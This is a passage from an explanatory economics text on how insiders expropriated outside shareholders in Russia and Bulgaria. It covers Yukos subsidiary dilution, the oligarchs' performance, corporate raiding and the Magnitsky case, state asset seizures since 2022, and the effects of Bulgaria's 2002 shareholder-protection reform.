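| Barrel of reserves in early 1995: Russian and Western owner | $0.10 | $5.50 | 98.2% |
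| Barrel of reserves: Yukos buyout price and Russian price in early 1995 | $0.0025 | $0.10 | 97.5% |
| Yukos share: after and before the fall | $0.06 | $6.00 | 99.0% |

(Fox and Heller describe the Russian price of a barrel as about a twentieth of the Western one, but the prices they quote make it a fifty-fifth.)

The prices from early 1995 predate the loans-for-shares auctions, so investors were valuing Russian oil at 2 percent of the Western price before the new owners had taken anything. Investors may have been expecting theft, and some Soviet-era managers were already stealing, but honest management would not have closed the whole gap.

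Russian energy companies had to sell much of their output at home, at prices the government kept below world levels. Taxes could exceed a company's entire profit. Investors also risked a future government taking the companies back. Debt reduced the value of the shares further, because shareholders own only what is left after lenders are paid. If Yukos owed $3 billion in 1995, when its shares were worth $646 million, the shares made up only 18 percent of the combined value of its debt and shares. A buyer who valued the whole business 18 percent lower would have paid nothing for the shares.

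The 17 companies had a market value of $20.8 billion. They would need to have been worth at least $208 billion under honest management, or 7.6 percent of the Western figure, for that to imply a near-total loss of 90 percent or more. If low domestic prices, taxes and political risk had each halved the Western figure in turn, the companies would still have been worth $344 billion, and insiders would account for a loss of 94 percent. If those problems had left only 3 percent of the Western figure, or $83 billion, the loss to insiders would be 75 percent.

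Actual market values don't show which is closer. Russia's 200 largest companies were together worth about $130 billion at the 1997 peak, but that price was already discounted for expected theft. The whole market was worth $549 billion by 2005, after a large rise in commodity prices. The 17 companies could plausibly have been worth $208 billion in 1999 if they had been run honestly, but nobody has shown this. The case for near-total loss is much stronger at the Yukos subsidiaries, where the votes, the share issues and the buyout price are on record.

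### The oligarchs' investment record

Treisman agrees that the oligarchs squeezed out minority shareholders, often unfairly, but he doubts that they stripped the companies themselves. Yukos's total assets grew from $4.7 billion in 1996 to $6.0 billion in 1999. This growth is weak evidence about how the outside owners fared, because a group's total assets don't shrink when the parent takes money or shares from a subsidiary's minority shareholders.

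His figures for spending on oil production are more informative, and they look worse for the oligarchs in 1999.

| Company | 1998 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | $467 million | $92 million | −80% |
| Sibneft | $194 million | $73 million | −62% |
| LUKoil | $447 million | $284 million | −36% |
| Surgutneftegaz | $627 million | $573 million | −9% |

The last two still had Soviet-era managers. All four companies had been through the same crash, although Yukos and Sibneft may have had less cash because of their debts. Owners who expected to keep their companies would normally try to protect future production. But in 1999 Khodorkovsky was also fighting the minority shareholders for the rest of the subsidiaries, which gave him some reason to delay investment until he no longer had to share the results with them. Institutional Investor's *Russian evolution* later described him in those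 years as a cash-strapped entrepreneur.

Both companies increased their spending again from 2000, and at the end of 2003 Yukos was worth $32.8 billion. Anyone who had kept a Yukos share through the collapse had more than recovered the loss. Outside shareholders in the subsidiaries who had swapped their shares for Yukos stock also benefited from the recovery, but Yukos had set the terms of the swap when the subsidiaries' shares were nearly worthless.

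## Why Russian privatization led to expropriation: the competing explanations

Economists broadly agree about what Russian insiders did to outside owners in the 1990s, but not about why. Some blame missing laws and courts. Others think the state had to give up its firms quickly and that the law would follow. A third view blames the way the state structured the firms and distributed their shares.

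### Law before owners

Black, Kraakman and Tarassova argue that Russia needed working institutions to curb self-dealing before it handed out control of large companies. By July 1994, Russia had turned 14,000 medium and large state firms into joint-stock companies, according to Hoff and Stiglitz's *After the Big Bang* (2004). It adopted shareholder protection laws only in 1995–96, and enforced them weakly.

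The order matters because early owners shape what comes later. Where the law is weak, dishonest buyers tend to outbid honest ones, and they can then use what they take to keep regulators weak. Black and colleagues report that managers and politically connected businessmen successfully opposed a strong securities commission. Black and colleagues eventually suggested that Russia renationalize some companies and sell them again. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, was just as critical of the oligarchs, saying they had left their companies close to bankruptcy.

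Russia's shareholder laws were about three years old when Yukos diluted the outside owners of its subsidiaries in 1999. Passing the laws earlier would not have been enough. Russia would also have needed honest judges and a determined regulator. It is unclear how a government that struggled to collect taxes could have produced them, or who would have run the firms in the meantime.

### Owners before law

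Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, worried more about politicians than about managers. Politicians use state firms to win votes and prevent unrest, for instance by making them keep workers they don't need. Suppose these extra workers cost a factory $5 million a year. The manager of a state factory bears none of the cost, so a small favour may persuade him to keep them. If he and other private shareholders own 60 percent of the factory, they lose $3 million a year and will want at least that much in subsidies. Privatization therefore makes political interference more expensive.

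Russia privatized quickly partly for political reasons. A slow programme would create few winners to defend it, and Boycko and colleagues thought that slowing privatization any further would stop it altogether. Shleifer and Vishny later added that the new owners would lobby for laws to protect their property, so that institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around". According to Guriev and Rachinsky's *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005), the economist Anders Åslund also saw the oligarchs as a force for recovery and reform.

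This is a good argument for getting politicians out of firms, but removing them does little to stop a manager from cheating the other shareholders. Boycko and colleagues also acknowledged that many Polish state firms had begun to restructure without privatization, under competition and tighter credit. They doubted that this would work in Russia, where politicians still had too much money to hand out.

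### Firm boundaries and insiders' shares

Fox and Heller (1999), in *Lessons from Fiascos in Russian Corporate Governance*, separate two failures that other accounts treat as one. A firm may earn less than it could, or it may not share its earnings with shareholders in proportion to their stakes. Fox and Heller trace both failures to the firms' original boundaries and to the large blocks of shares that insiders received. At the Tutayev Engine Factory, for example, the manager estimated that producing 1 rouble of output cost about 1.33 roubles. Managers may keep such a plant open to protect their own jobs, which destroys value even if nobody steals anything.

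The oil companies show how boundaries between companies can also encourage theft. If the state had made Yukos and its subsidiaries a single company with one set of shareholders, selling oil cheaply from the wells to head office would have hurt nobody. But these boundaries can't explain everything, since Sidanko's insiders tried to dilute shareholders in the holding company itself.

In *Property Rights in Context*, Woodruff (2003) argues that the rewards for breaking the rules differed between Russia and Poland more than people realise. Drivers speed more often than they drive on the wrong side of the road mainly because they gain more from speeding, not because the police are less strict about it. In Russia, privatization discouraged managers, workers, suppliers and future shareholders from bargaining with each other, so each group could gain by pushing the others out afterwards. In Poland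 these groups usually had to agree first, and a later fight would have put that agreement at risk. This explanation is plausible, but the reward for ignoring a shareholder also depends on whether a court will reverse the decision, so it's hard to separate rewards from enforcement.

### Why owners may not ask for law

Hoff and Stiglitz built a model to test the claim that private owners would demand the rule of law. In the model, each owner either builds up a firm or strips it. Owners who build want the rule of law, while those who strip oppose it. As more owners strip, the rule of law becomes less likely, which makes building less attractive to the others.

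In their numerical example, building is worth 1 to an owner if the rule of law arrives and 0.25 if it doesn't. Stripping is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how good the owner is at it, and owners are spread evenly over that range. The chance that the rule of law arrives is the square of the fraction of owners who build.

| Owners expected to strip | Chance of the rule of law | Expected value of building | Owners who then choose to strip |
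|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 0.86 | 14% |
| 30% | 49% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.44 | 56% |
| 67% | 11% | 0.33 | 67% |

If owners expect nobody to strip their firms, nobody does. But if they expect 10 percent to strip, 14 percent find it worthwhile, and the expected share keeps rising until two-thirds of owners are stripping. The average owner then gets about 0.56, although all of them could have had 1 under the rule of law.

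In the model, an owner can make billions by running Gazprom well only if he expects to keep the company. Otherwise he has reason to steal from it, which observers used to find puzzling. Oil and minerals make theft more likely because they are easy to strip. The freedom to move money abroad also makes it more likely, since an owner can steal in a country with weak rule of law and keep the proceeds where the law protects them. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15–20 billion a year between 1995 and 2001, or about 5 percent of GDP.

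The model assumes that no owner is powerful enough to get private protection from the state, which favors the optimists' case. In Russia some owners were powerful enough, which gave them even less reason to want courts that would protect everyone. The model is less realistic in making each owner choose between stripping and building, because some Russian owners first stripped a firm's outside shareholders and then built up the firm.

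### Theft under state ownership

If insiders were already stealing nearly everything from state firms, fast privatization did little extra harm. Treisman gives some evidence that they were, reporting that in 1995 Yukos's main production company was selling its oil through a network of Chechen gangsters. He adds that the worst asset-stripping scandals involved companies in which the state kept a large stake, such as Gazprom and the airline Aeroflot. He also says that oligarchs and Soviet-era managers stripped such companies to raise money to buy others.

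But Gazprom and Aeroflot were partly private by then, so they are as much a warning about partial privatization as about state ownership. In *Corporate Governance and Restructuring*, Roland (2001) found that state firms in the region generally behaved better than advocates of rapid privatization had predicted. Waiting would have done some harm, but probably less than they feared. Privatization also created new ways to steal, such as diluting the stakes of outside shareholders, which can't happen in a firm without them.

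The speed of privatization alone explains little. Ukraine privatized more slowly than Russia, but its businesses didn't end up trusting the courts either. In a 1999 survey that Hoff and Stiglitz cite, 75 percent of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan lacked confidence that the legal system would uphold their contracts and property rights. The figure was 25 percent in Poland, which also privatized slowly, and 55 percent in the Czech Republic, which privatized quickly. This evidence is indirect, because the survey measured trust in courts rather than how much insiders took.

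The method of privatization may matter more. Roland argues that giveaways tend to leave incumbent managers in charge, while a competitive sale selects whoever can make the most of the firm. His argument is convincing when the state sells a whole firm, but when it sells only a controlling stake and the law is weak, dishonest buyers again have the advantage. Open auctions would have raised more money for the Russian state but might not have found better owners.

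### What the owners did once they were secure

After Yukos's insiders squeezed out most of the subsidiaries' outside owners, the company began publishing accounts to international standards, appointed independent directors and paid dividends. Treisman reports that Khodorkovsky hired 20 executives from foreign firms and brought in the oil service company Schlumberger to improve extraction. Yukos's market value rose about 140-fold between the end of 1999 and the end of 2003.

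Russian courts had not improved nearly that much. A more likely reason is that the owners now held most of the shares and wanted to sell some at a good price. In firms where an oligarch was the largest owner, he held 79 percent on average by 2003, according to Guriev and Rachinsky. They think the oligarchs also wanted foreign investors as partners because the state would find it harder to expropriate foreigners.

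An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. An owner has 79 percent of a company that would be worth $30 billion if investors trusted him and $15 billion if they didn't. A bad reputation would cost him almost $12 billion when he sold his shares. The other shareholders' stake is worth only $6.3 billion, so he would lose by cheating them even if he could take all of it.

Judging by share prices, investors seem to have noticed a change at oligarchs' firms between Yeltsin's presidency and Putin's. *Oligarchs, institutional change, and firm valuation* (Maury and Liljeblom, 2006) compares the market value of 117 listed Russian firms with their book value. In 1998–99, under Yeltsin, the ratio of market to book value was about 60 percent lower at oligarchs' firms than at firms with other large owners. From 2000 to 2003, under Putin, the ratio was higher at oligarchs' firms than at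 firms with other private Russian owners. The result held when oil and gas companies were excluded, and for firms that oligarchs had controlled throughout.

Maury and Liljeblom credit better law and the oligarchs' loss of political influence. But the amended company law took effect only in 2002, and the average controlling stake in their sample rose from 38 to 54 percent over the period. They adjusted for its size, but not for whether an owner had finished squeezing out minority shareholders and was now hoping to sell.

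The owners did start to lobby for better laws, though selectively. In 2000 the oligarchs took over Russia's main business association and used it to push for lower taxes, land reform and competent courts. Guriev and Rachinsky found that the oligarchs put much less effort into banking reform and a strong competition authority, which would have helped their rivals. Owners of car factories won high tariffs on imported used cars.

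The oligarchs relied on an informal deal with the president to protect their own property. In July 2000 Putin offered to leave the results of privatization alone if they paid their taxes and didn't use their political power against him. Khodorkovsky later criticised corruption in the administration and funded opposition parties. The authorities arrested him in 2003 and pursued his oil company, Yukos, for taxes. Its shares fell to about a fifth of their earlier price even though oil prices were at record highs. The state then broke up the company.

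The reformers were partly right that secure owners would build up their firms. They were much less right that these owners would bring about the rule of law, since even the richest owner's property was protected only by a president's promise.

### How well the oligarchs' firms performed

Guriev and Rachinsky compared about 1,000 industrial firms by type of owner, allowing for industry, region and changes in capital and employment. In 2002 productivity grew about 8 percent more at oligarchs' firms, and 11 percent more at foreign-owned firms, than at firms with other private Russian owners. The oligarchs' firms had shown no significant advantage in earlier years, and their productivity level caught up with that of other private Russian firms only in 2002.

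A single good year is weak evidence. The oligarchs may have bought firms with better prospects, as Guriev and Rachinsky point out, or benefited from political connections. The study also measured output by sales revenue. When an insider stops selling a firm's goods cheaply to his own trading company, the firm's revenue rises even if it produces no more than before.

The same problem affects some of Treisman's most striking figures. Between 1996 and 2001, reported pretax profits rose 36-fold at Yukos, 10-fold at Sibneft and 5-fold at Norilsk Nickel, while the price of oil rose only from $21 to $24 a barrel. Yukos had been diverting profits in 1996, so part of its increase came from reporting profits that had previously been left out of its accounts.

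Physical output is harder to distort. From 1999 to 2003, production of oil and gas condensate rose by 62 percent at the companies sold to oligarchs (Yukos, Sibneft and Sidanko). It rose by 46 percent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, which Soviet-era managers ran, and by 15 percent at three state-owned companies. The comparison somewhat overstates the oligarchs' advantage, because Yukos and Sibneft had cut investment sharply in 1999 and so had more to recover. Two of the state-owned companies, Tatneft and Bashneft, also had older oil fields.

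The two studies define oligarchs differently. Treisman contrasts them with the Soviet-era managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, but Guriev and Rachinsky count those managers as oligarchs, along with the head of Tatneft. Their 8 percent figure therefore isn't evidence that the outside businessmen ran companies better than the old managers did. The businessmen did better in the oil figures, but the gap of 16 percentage points between them and the old managers is much smaller than the gap between either group and the state-owned companies.

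### Transfer or destruction?

The recovery in production suggests that most of the value outside owners lost in the oil companies was transferred rather than destroyed. The oil was still in the ground, and the new owners later invested heavily to extract it. Yukos and Sibneft together increased their spending on production by about 140 percent between 1998 and 2003, even though the 2003 figure covers only ten months.

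Some value was lost for good, including the production that Yukos and Sibneft gave up by investing so little in 1999. Fox and Heller note that unpunished cheating at one firm also makes it harder for other firms to sell shares. Nobody has measured how many honest Russian firms failed to raise money for this reason.

The rise in share prices after 1999 did not undo the dilution. Suppose an outside owner's shares in a Yukos subsidiary would have been worth $100,000 in 2003 without dilution. After an issue of 1.94 nearly free shares for every old one, they would be worth about $35,000. A higher oil price raises both figures in the same proportion, so the owner still has 65 percent less than he would have had under honest management, even if he ends up with more than he originally paid. An owner who sold in 1999 missed the recovery.

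Most of the gains went to the insiders who had squeezed out other shareholders. They held an average stake of 79 percent, so they received 79 cents of every extra dollar of share value. Many of the remaining shares probably belonged to investors who had bought after the worst of the expropriation. When the state moved against Yukos, those investors lost the same fraction of their money as Khodorkovsky did, to the government rather than to a controlling insider.

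## Taking whole firms through forged records and bribed courts in Russia

Tunneling leaves outside owners with their shares, even if the shares are worth almost nothing. From the late 1990s, many Russian owners lost the firm itself to people who had no right to control it. Russians call this *reiderstvo*, from the English word "raiding". A raider forges documents or bribes officials to change who is listed as the owner in official records.

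A majority stake protects its holder against most tunneling, because nobody else can make the firm sell its output cheaply or issue new shares, but it doesn't protect against a raider. The sole owner of a bakery can lose it if the company register lists a new owner and the police believe the register. As with dilution, taking everything is probably little harder for a raider than taking a part, and he has no stake of his own to damage.

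Raiding and tunneling sometimes overlapped. At the Yukos shareholder meetings of 1999, insiders who already controlled the companies benefited from a court order against the minority. Some victims of tunneling turned to raiders. According to a committee report described in a 2008 US embassy cable, which Scoop's *Cablegate* reproduces, minority shareholders often had no other choice after majority shareholders defrauded them. Elena Panfilova of the anti-corruption group Transparency International told the embassy that almost every Russian company had misappropriated something at some point, which gave raiders a pretext for calling in inspectors or the police.

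### How false papers became real ones

Officials who record or enforce ownership rely heavily on each other's documents, so one corrupt or careless official can mislead several honest ones. For example, if a registrar accepts a forged shareholders' resolution, the register shows a new director, and a judge or a buyer may then deal with that director in good faith.

*Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (Gans-Morse, 2012) describes several kinds of raid. Before a 2002 reform, raiders often bought up a healthy firm's debts and forced it into bankruptcy, where a bribed judge appointed a trustee who helped them take its assets. Other raiders used false company documents to claim a majority of the votes, or sued the firm before a corrupt judge who awarded them its property as compensation. Criminal cases put pressure on owners, who may agree to sell cheaply when facing prison and can do little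 to defend the firm once jailed.

The documents also protected the raider. Thomas Firestone points out in *Armed injustice* that a raider with a court judgment can say he is merely enforcing a legal right. When raiders attacked a meat-processing plant in Yekaterinburg in 2006, the police came but left, calling it a dispute between managers. At the Angarsk cement plant in 2007, raiders justified their occupation with search warrants from small courts far away. Several of those courts reversed their decisions once they realised that the raiders had deceived them, but by then the raiders had already used the warrants. Both cases come from Rochlitz (2013), *Corporate Raiding and the Role of the State in Russia*.

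### Why owners rarely got their property back

A raider who sold the property quickly made it much harder to recover. According to Vedomosti's *In-Depth* (2005), a good-faith buyer owned real estate from the moment of registration under Russia's Civil Code, and changes in 2004 strengthened such buyers' position. The former owner might prove the fraud in court and still be left with a claim against a company with no assets left.

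The rule has a sensible purpose. Suppose one building in fifty on the market is stolen and buyers can't tell which. If courts always returned stolen buildings to their former owners, buyers would pay about 2 percent less for every building, including those honestly owned. Protecting buyers removes that discount, but it puts the whole loss on the owners of the stolen buildings and lets thieves sell at full price. That may be a reasonable tradeoff where forged transfers are rare.

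In 2004 Moscow police investigated the owner of Plutos, another meat-processing firm, and asked him for company documents. They soon dropped the charges. Six months later, raiders used the documents to take over the firm. It changed hands six times in three months. The premises and equipment were sold and the company was dissolved before a court could hear the case.

### Hermitage Capital and the $230 million refund

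Hermitage was once the largest foreign investment fund in Russia, and William Browder ran its Moscow office. Three of Hermitage's Russian subsidiaries paid 5.4 billion roubles (about $230 million) in tax for 2006. Unless another source is named, the facts below come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019).

In June 2007 officers investigating a different company, Kameya, searched the offices of Hermitage's advisers and of Firestone Duncan, which did the subsidiaries' legal and accounting work. (The firm has no connection with Thomas Firestone.) The officers took documents and company seals that had nothing to do with Kameya, and the chief investigator refused to return the documents.

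In October a company called Logos Plus wrote to the three subsidiaries that it was claiming billions of roubles from them. It said a commercial court had transferred all three to a new owner on 30 July. Sergei Magnitsky, who headed Firestone Duncan's tax practice, said the subsidiaries had never dealt with Logos Plus. He looked up the subsidiaries in the state register and found them listed under a company called Pluton.

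The new managers then asked for the 2006 tax back, arguing that the subsidiaries had made no profit that year. The Logos Plus claims had presumably cancelled the profits on paper. Tax officials approved the applications, and on 26 December 2007 the treasury paid the full 5.4 billion roubles. One of the two banks that received the money later began to wind itself up. According to the Interior Ministry, a van carrying the bank's records crashed and exploded.

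The refund came from Russian taxpayers, so the thieves had used the firms to take someone else's money, much as looters at the American thrifts did. Hermitage lost the companies. In early 2008 its lawyers got the Logos Plus judgments overturned and won their appeal against the transfer of ownership, but their challenges to the re-registration failed, so they could not get the register changed back.

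### Magnitsky's arrest and death

In June 2008 Magnitsky told a special investigator about the refund and accused two police officers of misconduct. In November the police arrested him on suspicion of helping two other companies headed by Browder evade tax, partly by pretending to employ disabled people. Several of the supposed employees said their jobs had been a sham, and one said Magnitsky had paid him. Magnitsky replied that they had really worked there and that he had not prepared the companies' tax returns. Hermitage said in a statement, published in Scoop's *Legal Adviser with the Moscow-based US Law Firm Arrested by Russian Police*, that an investigator had already examined and closed the same case.

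Magnitsky spent almost a year in custody. In July 2009 prison doctors diagnosed gallstones and pancreatitis, and a surgeon recommended a further scan and planned surgery, but Magnitsky received neither. He died on 16 November 2009, aged 37. Guards had handcuffed him that evening. According to an official report, they had also used a rubber truncheon, though the officer who signed the report later called the mention of a truncheon a typing error.

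In 2011, experts at a Russian Health Ministry centre found that a lack of proper medical care had caused his death and that a truncheon could have caused some of his injuries. Investigators charged two prison doctors. They dropped one case because the time limit had expired, and a court acquitted the other doctor at the prosecutor's request.

The Russian authorities closed the investigation in March 2013 for "lack of any crime". They said that nobody had beaten Magnitsky, that they had found no link between the police and the tax fraud, and that the fraudulent financial documents bore different seals from the ones the police had taken. If the claim about the seals is true, it could help clear the police of the theft, but it also means the thieves succeeded using other seals, which makes the official checks look even weaker.

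A Russian court convicted Magnitsky of fraud after his death. In 2019, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his right to life and the ban on ill-treatment (Plachta, 2019, *European Court of Human Rights Finds Russia's Multiple Violations in Magnitsky Case*). The court also found violations concerning the length of his detention and the presumption of innocence. But it accepted that the authorities had reasonable grounds to suspect him (The Moscow Times, 2019).

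Russia's Justice Ministry said the European Court of Human Rights had found that Sergei Magnitsky's detention fully complied with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the American broadcaster VOA called that description misleading. The court awarded his widow and mother 34,000 euros, according to the Associated Press (2019). Their complaints were about his detention, death and trial, so the case did not settle who had stolen the companies or the tax money.

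### How common was raiding?

Estimates of the number of raids differ enormously. Rochlitz collected several of them:

| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's Auditing Chamber | Companies attacked each year | 60,000–70,000 |
| Chamber of Commerce and Industry | Cases in 2005 | 1,900 |
| Interior Ministry | Criminal cases under investigation in 2005 | 346 |
| A Moscow city deputy | Moscow firms raided each year | 300 |
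| Moscow's city prosecutor | Moscow cases in 2006 | 53 |

*The System of Putin* (Crawford and Bensmann, 2015) reports that Boris Titov, the Russian president's business commissioner, also spoke of about 70,000 companies a year and called raiding "a state-sponsored system of extortion". Nobody seems to have explained how the largest figures were calculated. Some may count any visit from an inspector looking for a bribe as a raid, and by the late 2000s Russian newspapers were calling all sorts of business disputes raids.

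Rochlitz made his own count from about 1,500 newspaper articles. He included a case only if two independent sources confirmed that the attackers had used illegal methods to try to take property. He found 312 cases between 1999 and 2010, peaking in 2005 and 2006. The true number could be several times higher, since raiders avoided publicity and reporting on them was dangerous. Some articles may have been attacks paid for by a rival. The count is useful as a minimum and as a sample of what raids were like, but not for estimating how likely a typical firm was to be raided.

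Estimates of the money involved are no better. Firestone (2008), in *Criminal Corporate Raiding in Russia*, cites an Interior Ministry figure of 120 billion roubles a year in illegal profits. The figure covers only the cases the ministry investigated, and he thinks the true amount was far higher.

There is no reliable conviction rate for raiders either. The closest figure, reported by Gans-Morse, is that only 10 to 15 percent of fraud and embezzlement cases in 2007 ended in a sentence, compared with 90 percent of murder cases. But many of the accused were business owners, not raiders. The researchers who calculated the figure concluded that police had opened a significant part of these cases for commercial reasons, because a case can frighten an owner into selling even if it never reaches trial. They accepted that fraud is also harder to prove than murder.

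Gans-Morse surveyed 301 firms in eight cities in 2010. Nearly 6 percent said the authorities had charged them with crimes they hadn't committed, and nearly 14 percent admitted using informal connections in the commercial courts. Yet 46 percent had used the courts to deal with a security problem in the previous three years, and most lawsuits between firms were about unpaid bills or broken contracts. A Moscow lawyer told him that connections mattered in big or political cases but not in medium-sized ones. So courts that were good enough for a supplier with an unpaid invoice could still be useless to an owner whose factory a powerful official wanted.

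### From private raiders to officials

Early raiders often worked for industrial groups that wanted a rival's factory. Some raiders had run protection rackets in the 1990s and used former colleagues in the police or security services to help with raids. Over time, officials began to choose the targets themselves. Rochlitz found illegal involvement by state agencies in 37 percent of raids from 1999 to 2002 and 61 percent from 2003 to 2010. Part of the increase may reflect newspapers' growing interest in corrupt officials, but Gans-Morse's interviews also suggest that officials became more involved. An activist told him that every official was looking for his "own little Yukos" after the arrest of Khodorkovsky in 2003.

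Raiders also moved to smaller firms. Their targets had about 3,000 employees on average in the early 2000s, compared with about 750 from 2005. Many of the later targets were shops, builders and service companies founded since the late 1990s. Their owners had usually built them from nothing, so the threat of a raid was a direct reason not to start a business.

Rochlitz also compared regions and found that raids were more common where the Kremlin's candidates won more votes and where elections showed more signs of manipulation. He suggests that Moscow may have tolerated theft by local officials who delivered votes, though he has no direct evidence of such a bargain. Raids were less common where the governor had been in office longer. This fits the controller's dilemma, in which an insider who expects to stay has more reason to let a firm grow. But governors may also have lasted longer in regions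 that were already quieter.

An owner can recover from a forged transfer only if the thief doesn't control both the register and the people who can correct it. Suppose a raider has a one in five chance of corrupting the registry and, separately, a one in five chance of corrupting the court that could reverse the change. He corrupts both one time in 25. If a single official can give orders to both, his chance rises to one in five, and the court adds no protection. This is why the move from private raiders to officials was dangerous for owners, even though it brought less violence. Tougher laws don't necessarily help. When the Kremlin proposed prison terms for raiders in 2010, lawyers quoted in EPAM Law's *Kremlin Tightens Screws on Corporate Raiders* (2010) warned that corrupt officials might use them against rightful shareholders.

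### Seizures since 2022

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian state has taken many firms openly, through its own prosecutors and courts. In June 2026 the Interior Ministry announced that the state had taken assets worth 550 billion roubles ($7.6 billion) linked to the jailed billionaire Vadim Moshkovich. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest seizure of the current wave.

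Kommersant's *Активы пошли другим путем* (2026) cites an estimate by the law firm NSP that the state seized private assets worth 980 billion roubles between January and August 2026, down from 2 trillion a year earlier. If that total includes Moshkovich's assets at the ministry's valuation, they make up 56 percent of it. Prosecutors are challenging fewer of the original privatizations and bringing more anti-corruption suits. That puts more owners at risk, because an owner who never bought anything from the state can still face a corruption charge.

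Seized assets' share of the value of Russian mergers and acquisitions is still rising, from 7 percent in 2024 to more than 20 percent in 2025 and 40 percent in 2026, according to h.ua's *Росія прискорила конфіскацію приватних активів для фінансування війни* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of other reporting. This could be consistent with NSP's falling total if ordinary deals have become scarce, or if the share counts assets when the state resells them rather than when it seizes them.

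Officially, most of these cases punish corruption or other crimes, but Russian economists cited by h.ua say most of the criminal charges are fabricated or far-fetched. Some owners may well have acquired their companies corruptly, given how the state sold them in the 1990s. The Wall Street Journal estimates that more than 90 percent of the seized assets go to state corporations or old friends of President Putin, according to ipress.ua's *росія посилює конфіскацію приватних активів*. The figure would be more informative if it separated the two groups, because an honest confiscation would also give assets to the state.

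Good relations with the Kremlin no longer keep an owner safe, according to the Wall Street Journal's reporting in NV's *No one is safe* (2026). The state can also take over a site without accusing its owner of anything. A decree of August 2026 lets it take temporary control of refineries, communications systems and other critical sites if their owners can't protect them from Ukrainian drones. h.ua reports that the decree could apply to at least 167 sites. Frightened by the seizures, some of the richest Russians have given the state budget hundreds of billions of roubles.

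## Law, disclosure and enforcement as limits on taking

Russian owners who lost their firms to raiders often had the law on their side but couldn't find an official willing to apply it. In Bulgaria in the late 1990s, by contrast, much of what insiders did to shareholders was legal. Bulgaria changed its rules in 2002, and that change is the closest thing to an experiment on whether law can stop insiders from taking nearly everything.

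### Bulgaria's new rules

A new government headed by the country's former king proposed the changes in December 2001. They formally took effect in June 2002, but the securities regulator enforced them from the start of that year.

Before the reform, Bulgarian shareholders had pre-emptive rights, which let them buy their portion of any new share issue, but they couldn't sell those rights. Since the reform, a listed company that issues shares has had to give its shareholders one warrant for every share they own. A warrant lets its holder buy new shares at the offer price. Shareholders have at least a month to use their warrants, and they can sell them on the stock exchange.

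In Sofarma's issue of 5.36 new shares for every old one, at 1 lev each, an owner who bought nothing stood to lose 78 percent of the value of their shares, since each share would fall from 13 lev to about 2.89. A warrant for each old share would let that owner sell the right to buy 5.36 new shares at 1.89 lev below their value. That right would be worth about 10.11 lev, enough to make up the whole loss. In practice the owner might get less, since the median Bulgarian share traded only three times a year.

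The reform also made freezeouts harder. A shareholder who reaches 50, 67 or 90 percent must offer to buy everyone else's shares. A company can leave the exchange only after its controlling shareholder has passed 90 percent, which ended the practice of going dark. The regulator estimates a fair value from expected cash flows and the prices of similar companies. The insider must pay at least the higher of that value and the three-month average market price, and a majority of the minority shareholders must agree.

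The average price used to set the minimum offer now leaves out large block trades, which some insiders had apparently used to lower it. Atanasov and colleagues give seven examples from before the reform. On average, the suspicious trades made up 89 percent of the volume and were priced 81 percent below other trades, which cut the minimum offer by about 72 percent. Shares in one company, Ropotamo, had traded at 13.66 lev or more until someone sold a large block at 1.12 lev.

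The two sets of rules depend on each other. Suppose a new share costs 1 lev and will be worth 2, but there is a three in four chance that the insider will soon force its owner to sell for 0.20. The share is then worth only 0.65 lev on average, so a sensible outsider won't buy it, even with a strong right to do so.

### What happened after the reform

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New shares outsiders bought, relative to their full portion | About 0% | Roughly 80–100% |
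| Freezeout price divided by annual sales, average | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Freezeout price divided by annual sales, median | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Average premium over the market price in a freezeout | 12% | 74% |

The figures for share issues come from 128 issues before the reform and 25 after it. Atanasov and colleagues also looked at 79 issues by delisted firms, which the new law didn't cover. Those firms excluded their outside owners as thoroughly after the reform as before it, so the change at listed firms is unlikely to have happened because Bulgarian insiders were behaving better in general.

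The freezeout figures are less solid because they rest on only 10 offers before the reform and 21 after it. A general rise in share prices doesn't explain the increase, since the price-to-sales ratios still quadrupled after Atanasov and colleagues divided each one by the average for firms that weren't being frozen out. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of firms that had gone dark without making an offer, so it probably understates the improvement.

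To see how the reform affected share prices, the researchers estimated how likely each firm had been to dilute its shareholders or leave the exchange, then compared changes at high-risk and low-risk firms. Before the reform, the average firm's market value, including its debts, was only 51 percent of the book value of its assets. This ratio rose about 10 percentage points more at firms with a dilution risk one standard deviation higher, and about 8 points more at firms with a delisting risk one standard deviation higher. Much of the rise came in the first quarter of 2002, when the regulator began enforcing the rules.

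Reported return on assets, by contrast, fell by about 5 percentage points more at firms where either risk had been one standard deviation higher, a large difference when the average return was 4 percent. Atanasov and colleagues think insiders who could no longer take shares took more of the firm's cash flow instead.

A version of their numerical example shows how a firm's shares can gain value while its profits fall. Investors see a three in four chance that an insider will take 60 percent of their stake by dilution. If he does, there is a three in four chance that he will then freeze them out at 60 percent below the remaining value. These risks reduce the shares to about 42 percent of their value under honest management. The reform stops both practices, but the insider starts diverting a quarter of the profit instead. The shares rise to 75 percent of that value, even though reported profit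 has dropped by a quarter.

Any other explanation for why high-risk firms became less profitable would also have to account for their higher share prices, and do so for two quite different groups of firms. The firms most likely to dilute their shareholders tended to be larger and have more debt, while those most likely to leave the exchange tended to be more profitable. Bulgaria also cut taxes in 2002, but this should have encouraged insiders to report more profit, not less.

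The reform came too late for shareholders in about 60 percent of the firms in the study, which had already left the exchange by the end of 2001. Atanasov's 85 percent estimate describes what majority owners could take before the new rules, and nobody has measured the equivalent since.

### Scoring the law in 72 countries

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence, because countries with good shareholder laws tend to have other advantages. The most detailed comparison is *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008), for which Djankov, La Porta and colleagues asked law firms around the world how their country's law would treat the same invented transaction.

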